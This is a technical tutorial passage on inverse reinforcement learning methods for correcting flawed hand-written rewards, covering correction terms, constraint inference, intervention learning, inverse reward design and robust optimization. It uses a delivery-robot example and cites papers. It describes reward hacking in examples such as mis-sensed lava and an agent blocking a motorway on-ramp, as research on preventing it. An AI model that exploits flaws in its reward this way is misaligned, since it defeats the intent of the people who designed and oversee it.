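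Fine-tuning suits a designer who has plenty of demonstrations and a hand-written reward that is roughly right everywhere but has errors too scattered to list in advance. It is a poor way to preserve a safety rule, because nothing in the second stage prevents the rule from being changed.

### Fine-tuning on a worldwide road network

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the same approach to a much larger problem. Its road graph has 200 million states, and the researchers used 110 million recorded trips for training and 10 million for validation. The hand-written reward was predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The researchers received these penalties as a finished formula and could not see everything that went into it. They fine-tuned every learned reward from the hand-written one.

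A route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. Worldwide, the fastest route was correct for 38.9% of driving trips. The hand-tuned penalties raised this to 42.8%, and the learned reward raised it to 49.6%. The paper reports the last increase, 6.8 percentage points, as a 15.9% improvement relative to the hand-tuned baseline.

For two-wheelers such as mopeds, the reported improvement is 24.1%, measured in nine metropolitan areas because worldwide data did not exist. Compared with using travel time alone, the hand-tuned penalties had increased the average overlap with riders' routes there but slightly reduced exact matches, from 45.1% to 44.8%.

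The largest model gives road segment e the reward

r(e) = r_net(features of e) + c_e.

The first part is a neural network that uses properties such as distance, speed limit, surface and road type. The second part, c_e, is a separate adjustable number for each segment, 360 million in all. Every c_e starts at zero, and the training objective includes an L1 penalty, proportional to the absolute size of c_e, that pushes it towards zero unless the recorded trips support a different value. The result is *sparse*, meaning most of these numbers stay at or near zero.

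In the experiments across the nine areas, the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7% of driving routes exactly. A neural network alone raised this to 46.3%, and adding the sparse part, which allows corrections to individual road segments, raised it to 50.3%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the sparse part. The network could have fixed a general error, such as misjudging how much people dislike unpaved roads, so many of the remaining errors were probably local facts that the road data got wrong or left out. The choice of IRL algorithm mattered far less, since the next-best one reached 50.1% with the same kind of reward.

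One such error was in Nottingham, where the map data marked a useful road as private property because it has a gate. The gate is never closed, but the hand-written reward heavily penalised the road and favoured a long, narrow detour. The sparse part learned a large positive adjustment for the gated segment. In Spokane, it learned a large negative adjustment for a segment that the map wrongly marked as drivable.

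The researchers found these cases by looking for the largest adjustments in each region. A designer could do the same to find probable mistakes in the original reward, but these selected examples don't show how often a large adjustment is right. The adjustments also don't generalise, since an adjustment for one gate in Nottingham doesn't help with a gate in Leeds. All the trips came from people using active navigation, some of whom were presumably following Google's own suggestions.

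### Adding a learned correction term

The sparse part of the Google Maps reward is an example of a correction term. In general, the designer keeps r_hand fixed and learns a function Δ to add to it:

r_corrected(s, a) = r_hand(s, a) + Δ(s, a).

Wulfmeier and colleagues proposed this at the end of their 2016 paper as the next step after fine-tuning. The network would then need to represent only what the designer had not considered. The flower-bed penalty was a correction term with one feature, and the same maximum entropy gradient can fit a Δ with many features. Researchers can also fit a correction term to human comparisons instead of demonstrations.

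Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form of the objective. Let J(π, r) be the average return of policy π under reward r, and let π_E be the experts' policy. The method solves

max over Δ, min over π: J(π_E, r_hand + Δ) − J(π, r_hand + Δ).

The maximisation changes Δ to increase the experts' lead over the agent, and the minimisation trains the agent to reduce that lead. A correction is acceptable if the experts' policy is optimal under the corrected reward.

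This condition alone does not ensure that the hand-written reward has any influence. Any reward R can be written as r_hand + (R − r_hand), so an unrestricted correction Δ can turn r_hand into any other reward. Even Δ = −r_hand satisfies the condition, because it makes the corrected reward zero everywhere and every policy optimal. The hand-written reward matters only if Δ is restricted, for example to a short list of features or by a penalty on large corrections. Choosing the restriction amounts to guessing where the designer went wrong.

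A wrong guess about what Δ should depend on leads to a wrong correction. Suppose the delivery experts penalise each minute by 0.5, half the designer's penalty of 1. Their odds of 9 to 1 for route B, which takes two minutes longer, then imply a flower-bed penalty of about 3.2, equivalent to 6.4 minutes of delay. If Δ can depend only on flower beds, the fit returns 4.2 as before and predicts the original trips perfectly. But on a street where the detour takes five extra minutes, the corrected reward is higher for crossing the flowers, while the experts would usually go around.

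Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, apply the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from existing data without trying new actions. Their outer level adjusts the correction until the agent's pattern of visits matches the experts'. The inner level trains a policy on the corrected reward, pessimistically discounting behaviour that the data do not support well. They report better performance than existing methods across several kinds of imperfect reward, including rewards that contradict the experts' preferences. However, matching the experts' visits tests only imitation, and does not establish that the correction would be right on another task.

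A correction term works best when the designer's reward is mostly right and the missing considerations are ones that people trade off against the rest. The designer must also be able to name the features the correction may depend on. A team with many millions of trips can learn one number per road segment, but a team with fifty recordings probably needs to limit the correction to a few features.

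### When a penalty is not enough

Sometimes the reward omits a strict rule rather than a trade-off. If route A crossed a school playground, the designer might want the robot to stay out no matter how much time the route saved. A learned penalty cannot guarantee this, because it is only as large as needed to explain the demonstrations.

Yue and colleagues use two paths to show how a correction that explains the expert's choice in one environment can fail in another. The unsafe path earns 2 under the known reward and the safe one earns 1, yet the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.5 at the unsafe state explains this choice by lowering the unsafe path's total to 0.5. In a slightly different environment, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The same correction lowers the unsafe path's total only to 1, so the agent still prefers it to the safe path.

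*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL) instead learns a rule about what the agent may not do and leaves the hand-written reward as it is. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Scobee and Sastry started from the maximum entropy model and gave probability zero to every trajectory that breaks a constraint. For a set of constraints C, an allowed trajectory τ has probability

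P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C),

where R(τ) is its total hand-written reward and Z(C) now adds up only the allowed trajectories. A constraint may forbid a state, an action or a feature. Adding one makes Z(C) smaller and the remaining trajectories more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

For the delivery robot, the hand-written reward predicts route A in 88% of trips. If all ten recordings show route B, forbidding the flower bed rules out route A and raises the probability of each recording from 12% to 100%. A penalty fitted to these recordings would keep growing, but a constraint explains them exactly. If a single recording shows route A, however, the constraint makes that recording impossible, so the method has to reject the constraint. The experts who take route A in 10% of trips would therefore prevent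 the method from learning anything about flower beds. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation and leave for future work constraints that experts usually, but not always, respect.

Inferred constraints can also forbid too much. Banning everything the experts did not do would make their demonstrations as probable as possible, but the agent could then only copy them. The usual aim, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it, is therefore to find the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the demonstrations.

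Checking candidate constraints one by one requires a finite list of them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar et al., 2020) extended the approach to continuous states and actions. Methods of this kind train a network to estimate how permissible each state and action is. They alternate between training an agent on the hand-written reward under the current constraints and updating the constraints, until the agent behaves like the experts.

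### What constraint learning assumes about the reward

These methods treat the reward as known and hold it fixed to narrow down the possible constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is necessary because many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. Yue and colleagues reason that if an action would earn more than the experts' policy earns and the experts never take it, the action must be forbidden, because otherwise the experts could have done better.

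This argument is sound only if the hand-written reward is correct apart from the missing prohibitions. If the reward's weights are also wrong, constraint learning infers prohibitions that do not exist. For example, if the designer forgot about fuel, experts who drive slowly to save it will appear to be obeying a speed limit, and the agent will then not drive faster even in an emergency.

Scobee and Sastry describe a way to reduce this risk when a baseline is available. They first learned a reward from recordings of people walking through an empty space, then added an obstacle and recorded people again. Since the reward already described how people walk, a change in their paths could reveal the obstacle.

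Constraints and correction terms are closely related. A constrained agent maximises its return under r_hand while keeping its average total cost under a learned cost function c below a limit. The standard solution is to maximise r_hand − λc, where the multiplier λ sets the penalty for breaking the constraint. This looks like a correction term with Δ = −λc. Earlier experiments had suggested that researchers could learn λc as one function without losing performance, and Yue and colleagues examined the drawbacks of that simplification.

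They proved an upper bound on the number of samples each method needs. The bound for learning constraints is larger than the bound for learning correction terms by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, or 10,000 when γ = 0.99. The difference in practice may not match the ratio of the bounds, but correction terms also converged faster in their experiments. In new environments, constraints did better than correction terms. They proved that a learned hard constraint keeps the agent out of any region forbidden in both the old environment and the new one, and derived conditions under which a correction term fails to do so.

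One experiment tested transfer in four small grid worlds where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid forbidden cells. In the original grids, the goal was worth 1 and the agent took a random action 5% of the time. In the new ones, the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15, and random actions rose to 10%. Agents with transferred correction terms entered forbidden cells, while agents with transferred constraints learned to avoid them and earned about as much as the experts. Raising the goal's value up to fifteenfold is a harsh test for a correction term fitted to a goal worth 1. Still, designers often rescale rewards or reuse them on new tasks, and they may not think to refit the correction term.

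Constraints can also fail to transfer because they depend on the robot's dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) finds that these methods approximate the *backward reachable tube*, the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the smaller set of failure states. Suppose the failure is falling into a pond. A robot with weak brakes that is rolling fast towards the water from two metres away cannot stop in time, so experts avoid that state as well as the pond, and a method that learns from their recordings cannot distinguish the two. The learned constraint therefore depends on the brakes, and would exclude more states than necessary for a robot with better brakes and too few for one with worse brakes.

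The paper suggests learning constraints from features that do not depend on the system's dynamics. Yue and colleagues changed the dynamics in their experiments only by adding a few more random actions, so their favourable result hardly tests this problem.

Learning constraints is the right choice when the hand-written reward already describes the task well and omits only absolute rules that every recorded expert follows.

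### Correcting the reward after each surprise

Fine-tuning, correction terms and constraints usually rely on demonstrations recorded before the agent acts. A person can instead watch the agent and demonstrate only when it does something wrong. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied this approach in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The agent faces a sequence of tasks, and whenever its behaviour surprises the person, they demonstrate what they would have done. The objective is to keep the number of surprises small.

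When only one penalty is unknown, a halving argument bounds the number of surprises. Suppose the true penalty for crossing a flower bed is equivalent to between 0 and 16 minutes of travel, and the delivery robot starts with that range. On each delivery, it must either cross one bed or take a detour that adds m minutes, where m varies by street. It treats the midpoint of its current range as the penalty, so it starts at 8 minutes.

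If it crosses a bed to save 10 minutes and the person objects, the penalty must be more than 10, and the range shrinks to 10–16. If it takes a five-minute detour that the person considers pointless, the penalty must be less than 5, and the range shrinks to 0–5. Every surprise rules out the midpoint and everything on one side of it, so the range shrinks by at least half. A wrong choice also costs less than half the current range, because m always lies between the midpoint and the true penalty. If the range starts at W minutes and the person objects only to mistakes that cost more than ε minutes, then

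number of surprises < log₂(W / ε).

With W = 16 and ε = 1, there can be at most three surprises, however many deliveries the robot makes. Reducing ε to 0.1 raises the maximum to seven. The bound holds even if someone picks the most awkward streets. It does not limit when the surprises occur, so the third could come after a thousand uneventful deliveries.

With several unknown penalties, the possible values fill a region instead of a range, and each surprise cuts off part of it. If the robot acts using the penalty values at the region's centre of gravity, each cut removes at least 37% of the volume, by a standard result in geometry. Reducing the region's width tenfold in d directions reduces its volume by a factor of 10ᵈ, so the number of surprises needed grows roughly in proportion to d. That is acceptable for five penalties but much less so for a neural network with thousands of weights.

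The argument also requires the person to be consistent. If the true penalty is 12 minutes and the person carelessly objects to a five-minute detour, the range becomes 0–5 and permanently excludes the true value. The experts who take route A in 10% of trips would eventually make such a mistake. A probabilistic model that makes some values less plausible without eliminating them tolerates such mistakes better, but it lacks the simple guarantee.

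### Learning from interventions

The closest practical equivalent is a person who supervises a robot and takes over when it misbehaves. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEReQ*, use such interventions to learn a correction term, which they call a *residual reward*. They assume that

r_expert = r + θ_R · f_R,

where r is the reward behind the robot's existing policy, f_R contains the features on which the person disagrees with it, and θ_R contains their weights. They fit θ_R with the maximum entropy gradient, using the interventions as demonstrations.

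The method needs the existing policy but not the formula for r. Under the maximum entropy model, the policy's action probabilities reflect the long-term value of each action, so the algorithm can add the residual's value to them directly. The method could therefore improve a robot whose original reward function has been lost. This depends on the policy being close to optimal for r. If the original training went badly, the residual will also have to make up for the policy's mistakes.

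In one simulated task, a robot arm could push a wine bottle anywhere along its height, but a simulated expert preferred to push near the bottom. The researchers knew the expert's reward and used it to score each method. The expert averaged −116, compared with −141 for MEReQ, −158 for the best method that copied the interventions directly, and −214 for relearning the complete reward from the same starting policy. On average, MEReQ also needed fewer intervention samples than the other methods to bring the share of time under expert control below 5%, 10% or 15%.

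The simulated expert differed from the robot in exactly the way the method assumes, which gives the method an advantage. The researchers also tested it with real people supervising a simulated car and a physical arm. It needed fewer interventions than the methods that relearned the whole reward, but each method had only three trials.

A person who does not intervene also provides information. MEReQ can treat the early part of each uninterrupted stretch as acceptable behaviour and add it to the demonstrations. It leaves out the last part before a takeover because the robot may already have been going wrong. This made training more stable when interventions became rare. The method assumes that the person is paying attention, but someone may stop paying attention after watching a robot behave well for an hour.

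*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) analyses when penalising interventions brings an agent closer to the expert. Let φ mark the states and actions where the person intervenes. Using −φ as a residual reward helps, to a first approximation, if

Σ φ(s, a) · (agent's visits − expert's visits) > 0.

Interventions should happen mainly in situations that the agent enters more often than the expert would. If a nervous supervisor grabs the controls whenever the delivery robot passes close to a flower bed, including on route B, many interventions will happen in places the experts also go. Penalising these interventions could push the robot away from the correct route.

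Correcting the reward after the agent behaves unexpectedly makes sense when a person can supervise the agent anyway, mistakes do little harm or the person can stop them in time, and the reward is missing only a few things. It would be a poor choice if the reward might ignore something as harmful as collisions.

A robot can also ask for help before it behaves unexpectedly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot identifies features that ordinary demonstrations leave underspecified and asks the person for extra demonstrations given with those features in mind. It then refits the reward to both sets instead of adding a correction term. Standard IRL would pool all the demonstrations, as if the person had paid equal attention to everything. The paper's method uses one shared set of reward weights θ but gives each set of demonstrations its own values of β, which describe how closely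 the person's behaviour follows each part of the reward.

If the first deliveries came from someone in a hurry who hardly noticed the flower beds, crossing one would then count as weak evidence about flowers but still as good evidence about time. The extra demonstrations would mostly determine the flower-bed penalty. But people who have just been asked about flower beds may take more care around them than usual, and setting β too low for the first set of demonstrations would hide that difference.

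## What does the hand-written reward itself say about the true one?

Demonstrations and interventions take an expert's time, whereas the hand-written reward is evidence about the true reward that the designer has already supplied. She presumably tested it and kept it because the behaviour looked right, so it should be a good guide in situations like the ones she tested and a poor one elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method of the same name (IRD), which treats the hand-written reward as an observation and calculates which true rewards could have led a competent designer to write it.

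### From the written reward back to the true one

IRD assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour, judged by the true reward, in the environment she had in mind. Let M be that training environment, θ_hand the weights of the hand-written reward, and θ a candidate for the true weights. Then

P(θ_hand | θ, M) = exp(β · J(θ_hand; θ)) / Z(θ).

J(θ_hand; θ) is the average return, scored with θ, of a robot that optimises θ_hand in M. The number β describes the designer's skill. If β is 0, she writes rewards at random, and if it is large, she nearly always writes one of the best. Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

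P(θ | θ_hand, M) ∝ P(θ_hand | θ, M) · P(θ),

where the prior P(θ) is how plausible each candidate was before anyone saw the hand-written reward. The result, called the posterior, is a probability for each candidate.

The calculation needs Z(θ) because its value differs between candidates. A candidate that gives high reward to everything makes the exponential large whatever the designer wrote, and dividing by Z(θ) corrects for this. But computing Z(θ) exactly requires finding the best behaviour for every reward the designer could have written, and there are usually infinitely many.

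Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a finite sample of rewards, solves the planning problem for each and adds up the results. The second replaces the sum over rewards with the sum over trajectories from maximum entropy IRL. In effect, this optimises the hand-written reward in M, records what the robot does, and runs ordinary IRL as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times, where β is larger the more the designer is trusted.

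### The delivery robot on untested ground

Suppose the designer tested the delivery robot only on paved ground. None of those trips crossed a flower bed, so the hand-written reward is equally likely under every possible flower-bed penalty. The tests provide evidence about how the true reward counts minutes, but they leave the prior over the penalty unchanged. Suppose that prior gives penalties of 0 and 3 equal probability.

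| Route | Return if the penalty is 0 | Return if it is 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −7 | −5.5 | −7 |
| B | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximises its average score across the possible rewards takes route A. This is the same as planning with the average reward, which here has a penalty of 1.5, so the robot behaves as if it were certain of that penalty. A robot that plans for the worst case takes route B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used worst-case planning. They sampled rewards from the posterior and chose the trajectory whose lowest score across the sample was highest.

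The same calculation can include a demonstration. Under the maximum entropy model, an expert takes route B with probability 0.12 if the penalty is 0 and 0.73 if it is 3. One demonstration of route B therefore raises the probability that the penalty is 3 from 50% to 86%. The average penalty becomes 2.6, so even a robot that maximises the average reward goes around the flowers.

In worst-case planning, the robot's choice depends on the reference point it scores routes against. If it scores each route relative to route A, A scores 0 under both penalties while B scores −2 or +1. The worst case for B is −2, so the robot chooses A and tramples the flowers. If it scores the routes relative to B, it chooses B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results with the average features of behaviour in the training environment. They warn that the best choice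 probably depends on the situation. In their tests the training and test maps were similar, so a path much like the familiar ones was usually available.

### Testing the idea in Lavaland

Their experiments used Lavaland, a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5% lava, and the researchers counted how often the robot entered it.

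In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer's tests gave no evidence about the weight the reward should give it. A second version imitated reward hacking with two sensors that agreed throughout training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the hand-written reward literally could head for the lava if the reward relied on the wrong sensor. With IRD and worst-case planning, the robot avoided lava reliably in both versions. In the first, it treated the weight on lava as unknown and planned for a bad value. In the second, it went to the place that both sensors read as the target.

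The harder versions had no lava detector. Each terrain produced a noisy reading of 50 numbers, and the designer wanted +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted a reward directly to 1,000 sample readings, IRD worked about as well as before. It did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label terrain as dirt, grass or target and then attached rewards to the labels. The classifier had to give lava one of those three labels, so it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target. When using IRD, it is therefore safer to keep the raw measurements, since a classifier can discard the signs that a situation is new.

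The maps were small and two-dimensional, the rewards were weighted sums, and the researchers wrote the designer's mistakes themselves. The experiments support the claim that IRD helps when a designer forgets to consider something, but they do not test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes it assumes.

The robot also avoids good things that are new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which a cautious robot would avoid just as it avoids the lava. Worst-case planning makes the robot even more cautious because it ignores how likely each reward is. If the flower-bed penalty were 0 minutes with probability 99% and 50 minutes with probability 1%, the average penalty would be half a minute, yet the robot would accept a detour of almost 50 minutes to avoid one bed. It would deliver very few parcels if it did this for every unfamiliar surface.

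### When the hand-written reward already fails in testing

IRD's central assumption fits the trial and error that Booth and colleagues found among practitioners. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead makes the simplifying assumption that the hand-written reward is independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed. If that were true, knowing where designers had tested a reward would not help anyone decide which parts of it to distrust.

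But the assumption fails when the reward already produces bad behaviour in training and the designer keeps it anyway. Suppose the true flower-bed penalty is 3 and she did test the robot beside a flower bed, but checked only the arrival times. The robot took route A, and she was satisfied. For simplicity, assume she could have written only two rewards, one leading to route A and the other to route B. With β = 1, she would write the first with probability 0.88 if the penalty were 0, and 0.27 if it were 3. IRD therefore lowers the probability of the correct penalty from 50% to 23%. The probability falls further if we assume she is more skilled, dropping below 1% with β = 5.

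Improvements in the agent can cause the same problem. In Pan and colleagues' motorway task, only the larger networks blocked the on-ramp. A designer who had watched only a small network would not have seen the blockage, let alone approved it. IRD would still count it as behaviour she approved if the calculation used the optimal behaviour for her reward instead of the behaviour she saw. The formula allows the behaviour of a weaker agent to be used instead, but someone has to record which agent she tested.

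Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's errors is simple and does not cover systematic bias. If a reward visibly fails in training, as the boat-racing score did, its designer needs another kind of evidence, such as comparisons between clips of the agent's behavior.

### Asking the designer more questions

A robot that is uncertain about its reward could ask the designer instead of avoiding everything new. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a flight-booking assistant. Alice will pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She writes a reward of −1 per dollar and −5 per stop. The assistant correctly picks a $7 non-stop flight, so she never notices that she forgot overnight flights. IRD can learn from her reward only that the $7 flight was the best available, which doesn't show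 how she feels about overnight travel.

The active version of IRD shows Alice a small set of reward functions and asks which is best. None of them has to lead to the flight she wants most. In one question, the first reward would lead the assistant to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the second an $8 daytime flight. Alice chooses the second, so the assistant infers that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. Comparing poor options this way can reveal a full ranking of the rewards, which for five rewards is one of 120 possible orders, whereas ordinary IRD learns only which of the five comes first.

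Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight choice and on a 10-by-10 grid with hot and cold objects. They inferred the reward in one training environment, asking 20 questions, and then measured *regret*, the amount of true return lost by not acting optimally, in 100 new environments. Showing all the rewards at once worked best for the first question, but showing small sets led to lower regret after as few as five questions. Choosing the most informative questions worked much better than choosing them at random. However, the designers were simulated and made exactly the kind of errors the inference assumed. Real people might find it hard to compare two bad policies.

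Questions about reward functions can't reveal a missing feature if the training environment contains no example of it. On paved ground, the robot makes the same trips whatever the penalty for flower beds, so the designer has nothing to compare. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) therefore has the robot propose new environments. The robot keeps a set of plausible true rewards, estimates how much the designer's answer in each candidate environment would narrow that set, and presents the environment that would narrow it most. The designer then revises her reward to work there too. In a simplified driving task, this improved behaviour in unseen environments faster than waiting for the designer to run into failures. The delivery robot would propose a test street with a flower bed. However, it can only propose environments that its simulator can produce, so someone must already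 have thought to include flower beds in the simulator.

### Writing one reward per environment

Each new test environment also makes the designer's job harder, because a change that fixes one environment can break another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate reward for each. They treat each reward as evidence about one shared true reward and multiply the likelihoods:

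P(θ | all the rewards) ∝ P(θ) · Π P(θᵢ | θ, Mᵢ),

where θᵢ is the reward she wrote for environment Mᵢ. The robot then plans with the average of this distribution. One reward may be wrong about flower beds because its street had none, while another fills the gap.

In tests of the method, 30 people designed rewards for grid worlds and 60 designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Across both tasks, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing one for all of them, and the result had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated the separate approach 84.6% higher for ease of use. Separate rewards still did better when the researchers also applied IRD to the single reward, so splitting up the work itself helped.

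The advantage of separate design depended on how the task was divided. In a follow-up with five types of terrain, separate design did best when each environment contained three or four of them. It did only about as well as joint design when each environment contained two types, because the trade-offs were trivial, or all five, because the designer then had to solve the whole problem each time. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, separate design still had lower regret, but the time it saved was no longer statistically significant.

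These are some of the best results in this line of work because real people wrote the rewards. But the researchers showed participants the correct trajectory and asked them to reproduce it. That tests whether people can turn a known behaviour into numbers, which Booth and colleagues found surprisingly hard, but not whether they can notice that a behaviour is wrong.

### Clues in the state of the world

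Evidence about forgotten preferences may also be lying around before the robot starts. If people have walked between the shop and the customer for years and the flower bed is still intact, they have probably been going around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed a method that infers preferences from a single snapshot of the environment. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), works like maximum entropy IRL with nearly all of the demonstration missing:

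1. Start with a candidate reward for the people who lived there.
2. Consider every sequence of actions that could have ended in the present state, weighted by its probability under that reward.
3. Adjust the reward to make the present state more probable, and repeat.

The robot then optimises the inferred reward plus a multiple λ of the hand-written one. In one grid world, the hand-written reward was only for reaching a door, and a vase stood in the way. RLSP inferred a penalty for breaking vases because the vase was still intact, and a person who did not care about it would probably have broken it already. The robot walked around the vase.

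Penalising all large changes to the environment would also have saved the vase. The methods differed in a room with a toy train that needed batteries. Only one of the original two batteries was left, and the train was still running. RLSP inferred from this that people wanted the train to run, and used the last battery to keep it going. The two methods that penalised change in general did not use the battery, so the train stopped.

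RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that the person cared about it, and the robot broke it, whereas the methods that penalised change left it alone. RLSP succeeded in the same room when the researchers did not give it the person's starting position, because some of the person's possible routes then passed the vase. If the assumed past is too long, RLSP still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much people wanted to do things they had only just begun, such as picking apples.

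All these tests used small grids with known dynamics and hand-chosen features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned networks and reproduced a skill in the MuJoCo physics simulator from one state sampled from an optimal policy. This was a step towards deep reinforcement learning, but reproducing a skill is closer to imitation than to correcting a reward.

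### Combining rewards that conflict

RLSP's inferred reward tends to favour leaving things as they are, while the hand-written one usually favours some change. Adding them is simple but hides the disagreement. For example, adding the hand-written reward of −1 per minute to a learned reward of −1 per minute and −4.2 per flower bed gives −2 per minute and −4.2 per flower bed. Crossing a bed is then penalised only as much as 2.1 extra minutes. The robot still chooses route B, but only narrowly, and the sum doesn't show that the hand-written reward gave flower beds no weight.

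Multiplying likelihoods works well if both models of human behaviour are right. But in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) point out that a strong conflict usually means at least one model is wrong. Every candidate reward is then very unlikely given one source or the other, and the candidates left with the most probability may be meaningless. They prefer to keep a wide range of rewards until there is more evidence.

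Multitask inverse reward design (MIRD) mixes the behaviours that two rewards produce instead of mixing their weights. It picks a random proportion, simulates that share of trips with an agent that follows the first reward and the rest with one that follows the second, then uses IRL to find one reward that explains the mixture. Repeating this produces a distribution over rewards. The delivery robot takes route A in 88% of simulated trips under the hand-written reward and in 10% under the learned one. With enough trips in each mixture and the weight on minutes fixed, MIRD produces flower-bed penalties between 0 and 4.2.

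Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that following any reward in this distribution earns at least as much true return as following the worse of the two original rewards. The bound applies to agents that choose actions in the same slightly random way as the IRL model. Adding the two rewards gives no such guarantee, because following the sum can lead to a compromise that gives up something both original behaviours preserved.

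MIRD assumes that whatever the two rewards agree on is right. In a simulated kitchen, one reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. The agent avoided actions that would rule out something it might later need to do. With MIRD it made dough, which suits cake and toast but uses up the flour for pasta. With a variant that mixes the weights of each feature separately, it left the flour alone, because the variant allowed for both strong preferences being mistakes. If the experts in the recordings trampled flowers as readily as the designer's robot did, MIRD would preserve that behaviour. The variant would help only if at least one of the two rewards included a flower-bed penalty.

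Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran their experiments in one small kitchen environment, and in most of them they wrote both rewards themselves. When they combined a hand-written reward with one inferred by RLSP, both rewards favored baking a cake. They did not test the harder case, in which a learned reward conflicts with the designer's in a realistic environment. They also note that a deep version could require a prohibitive amount of computation, since each sample from the distribution would require a complete run of IRL.

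### Worst-case planning in deep reinforcement learning

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from Laidlaw and colleagues' idea that a reasonable hand-written reward correlates with the true one under ordinary behaviour. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the hand-written one over the states and actions of a reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. There are infinitely many such rewards, but the worst one for any given policy has an exact formula, so they can train a neural network against it without sampling rewards.

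The resulting objective is a lower bound on how much the agent improves on the reference policy under the true reward:

improvement ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

G is the agent's gain in hand-written reward over the reference policy, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their visits. G is in standard deviations of the hand-written reward, and the improvement in true reward is in standard deviations of the true reward. Suppose G = 1 and χ² = 2. If r = 0.9, the true reward improves by at least 0.46. If r = 0.5, the lower bound is −0.37, so the agent's policy could be worse than the reference.

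In five simulated environments, this method had better worst-case returns than the approach of Laidlaw and colleagues, which optimises the hand-written reward with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. It also had higher average returns and less variation over a wide range of correlations. The average returns are the more persuasive result, because training for worst-case returns gives the method an advantage in the worst-case comparison. The designer still has to choose r, which nobody can measure without the true reward.

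*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes the milder response of weakening the agent's updates where the hand-written reward probably overstates the true one. This depends on a good estimate of where that happens.

Liu and colleagues' method makes the agent too cautious, as in Lavaland. A correlation measured only where the reference policy goes doesn't limit the true reward anywhere else, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy imitates experts who always take route B, the agent has to stay off the flower bed even when roadworks turn route B into a 40-minute detour. Recordings of the 10% of trips on which experts do cross the flower bed would let the method consider route A.

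## How much of the true reward can demonstrations reveal?

Recordings of experts crossing the flower bed would narrow the range of possible true rewards, but no number of recordings would narrow it to one. Some ambiguity would remain even if the experts never made mistakes, and their mistakes would add more.

### Many rewards explain a perfect expert

Suppose an expert always picks the route with the highest true reward and so always takes route B. These trips show that the flower-bed penalty w is more than 2 minutes, but w could be 2.1 or 500. The earlier estimate of 4.2 was possible only because the experts took route A on 10% of trips. A perfect expert's trips therefore reveal less about w than those of an expert who makes occasional mistakes, provided the mistakes follow the maximum entropy model.

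Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the best behaviour, and adding the same constant to every step often doesn't either. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the ambiguity between such rewards representational and consider it superficial. In tasks that end, though, adding a constant can change which behaviour is best. Adding 1 per minute to the designer's −1 would make every delivery time equally good. The constant is harmless only if the robot receives it equally often whatever it does, for instance because it keeps receiving it after arrival.

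A less obvious change is *potential-based shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, the potentials of all intermediate states cancel along a trip, leaving Φ(customer) − Φ(shop). This is the same for every route, so the ranking of routes doesn't change. With discounting and no fixed end, every policy's return changes by −Φ(start) instead. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping always preserves the optimal policy, and that no other change to the reward does so in every environment, apart from positive rescaling and adding a constant.

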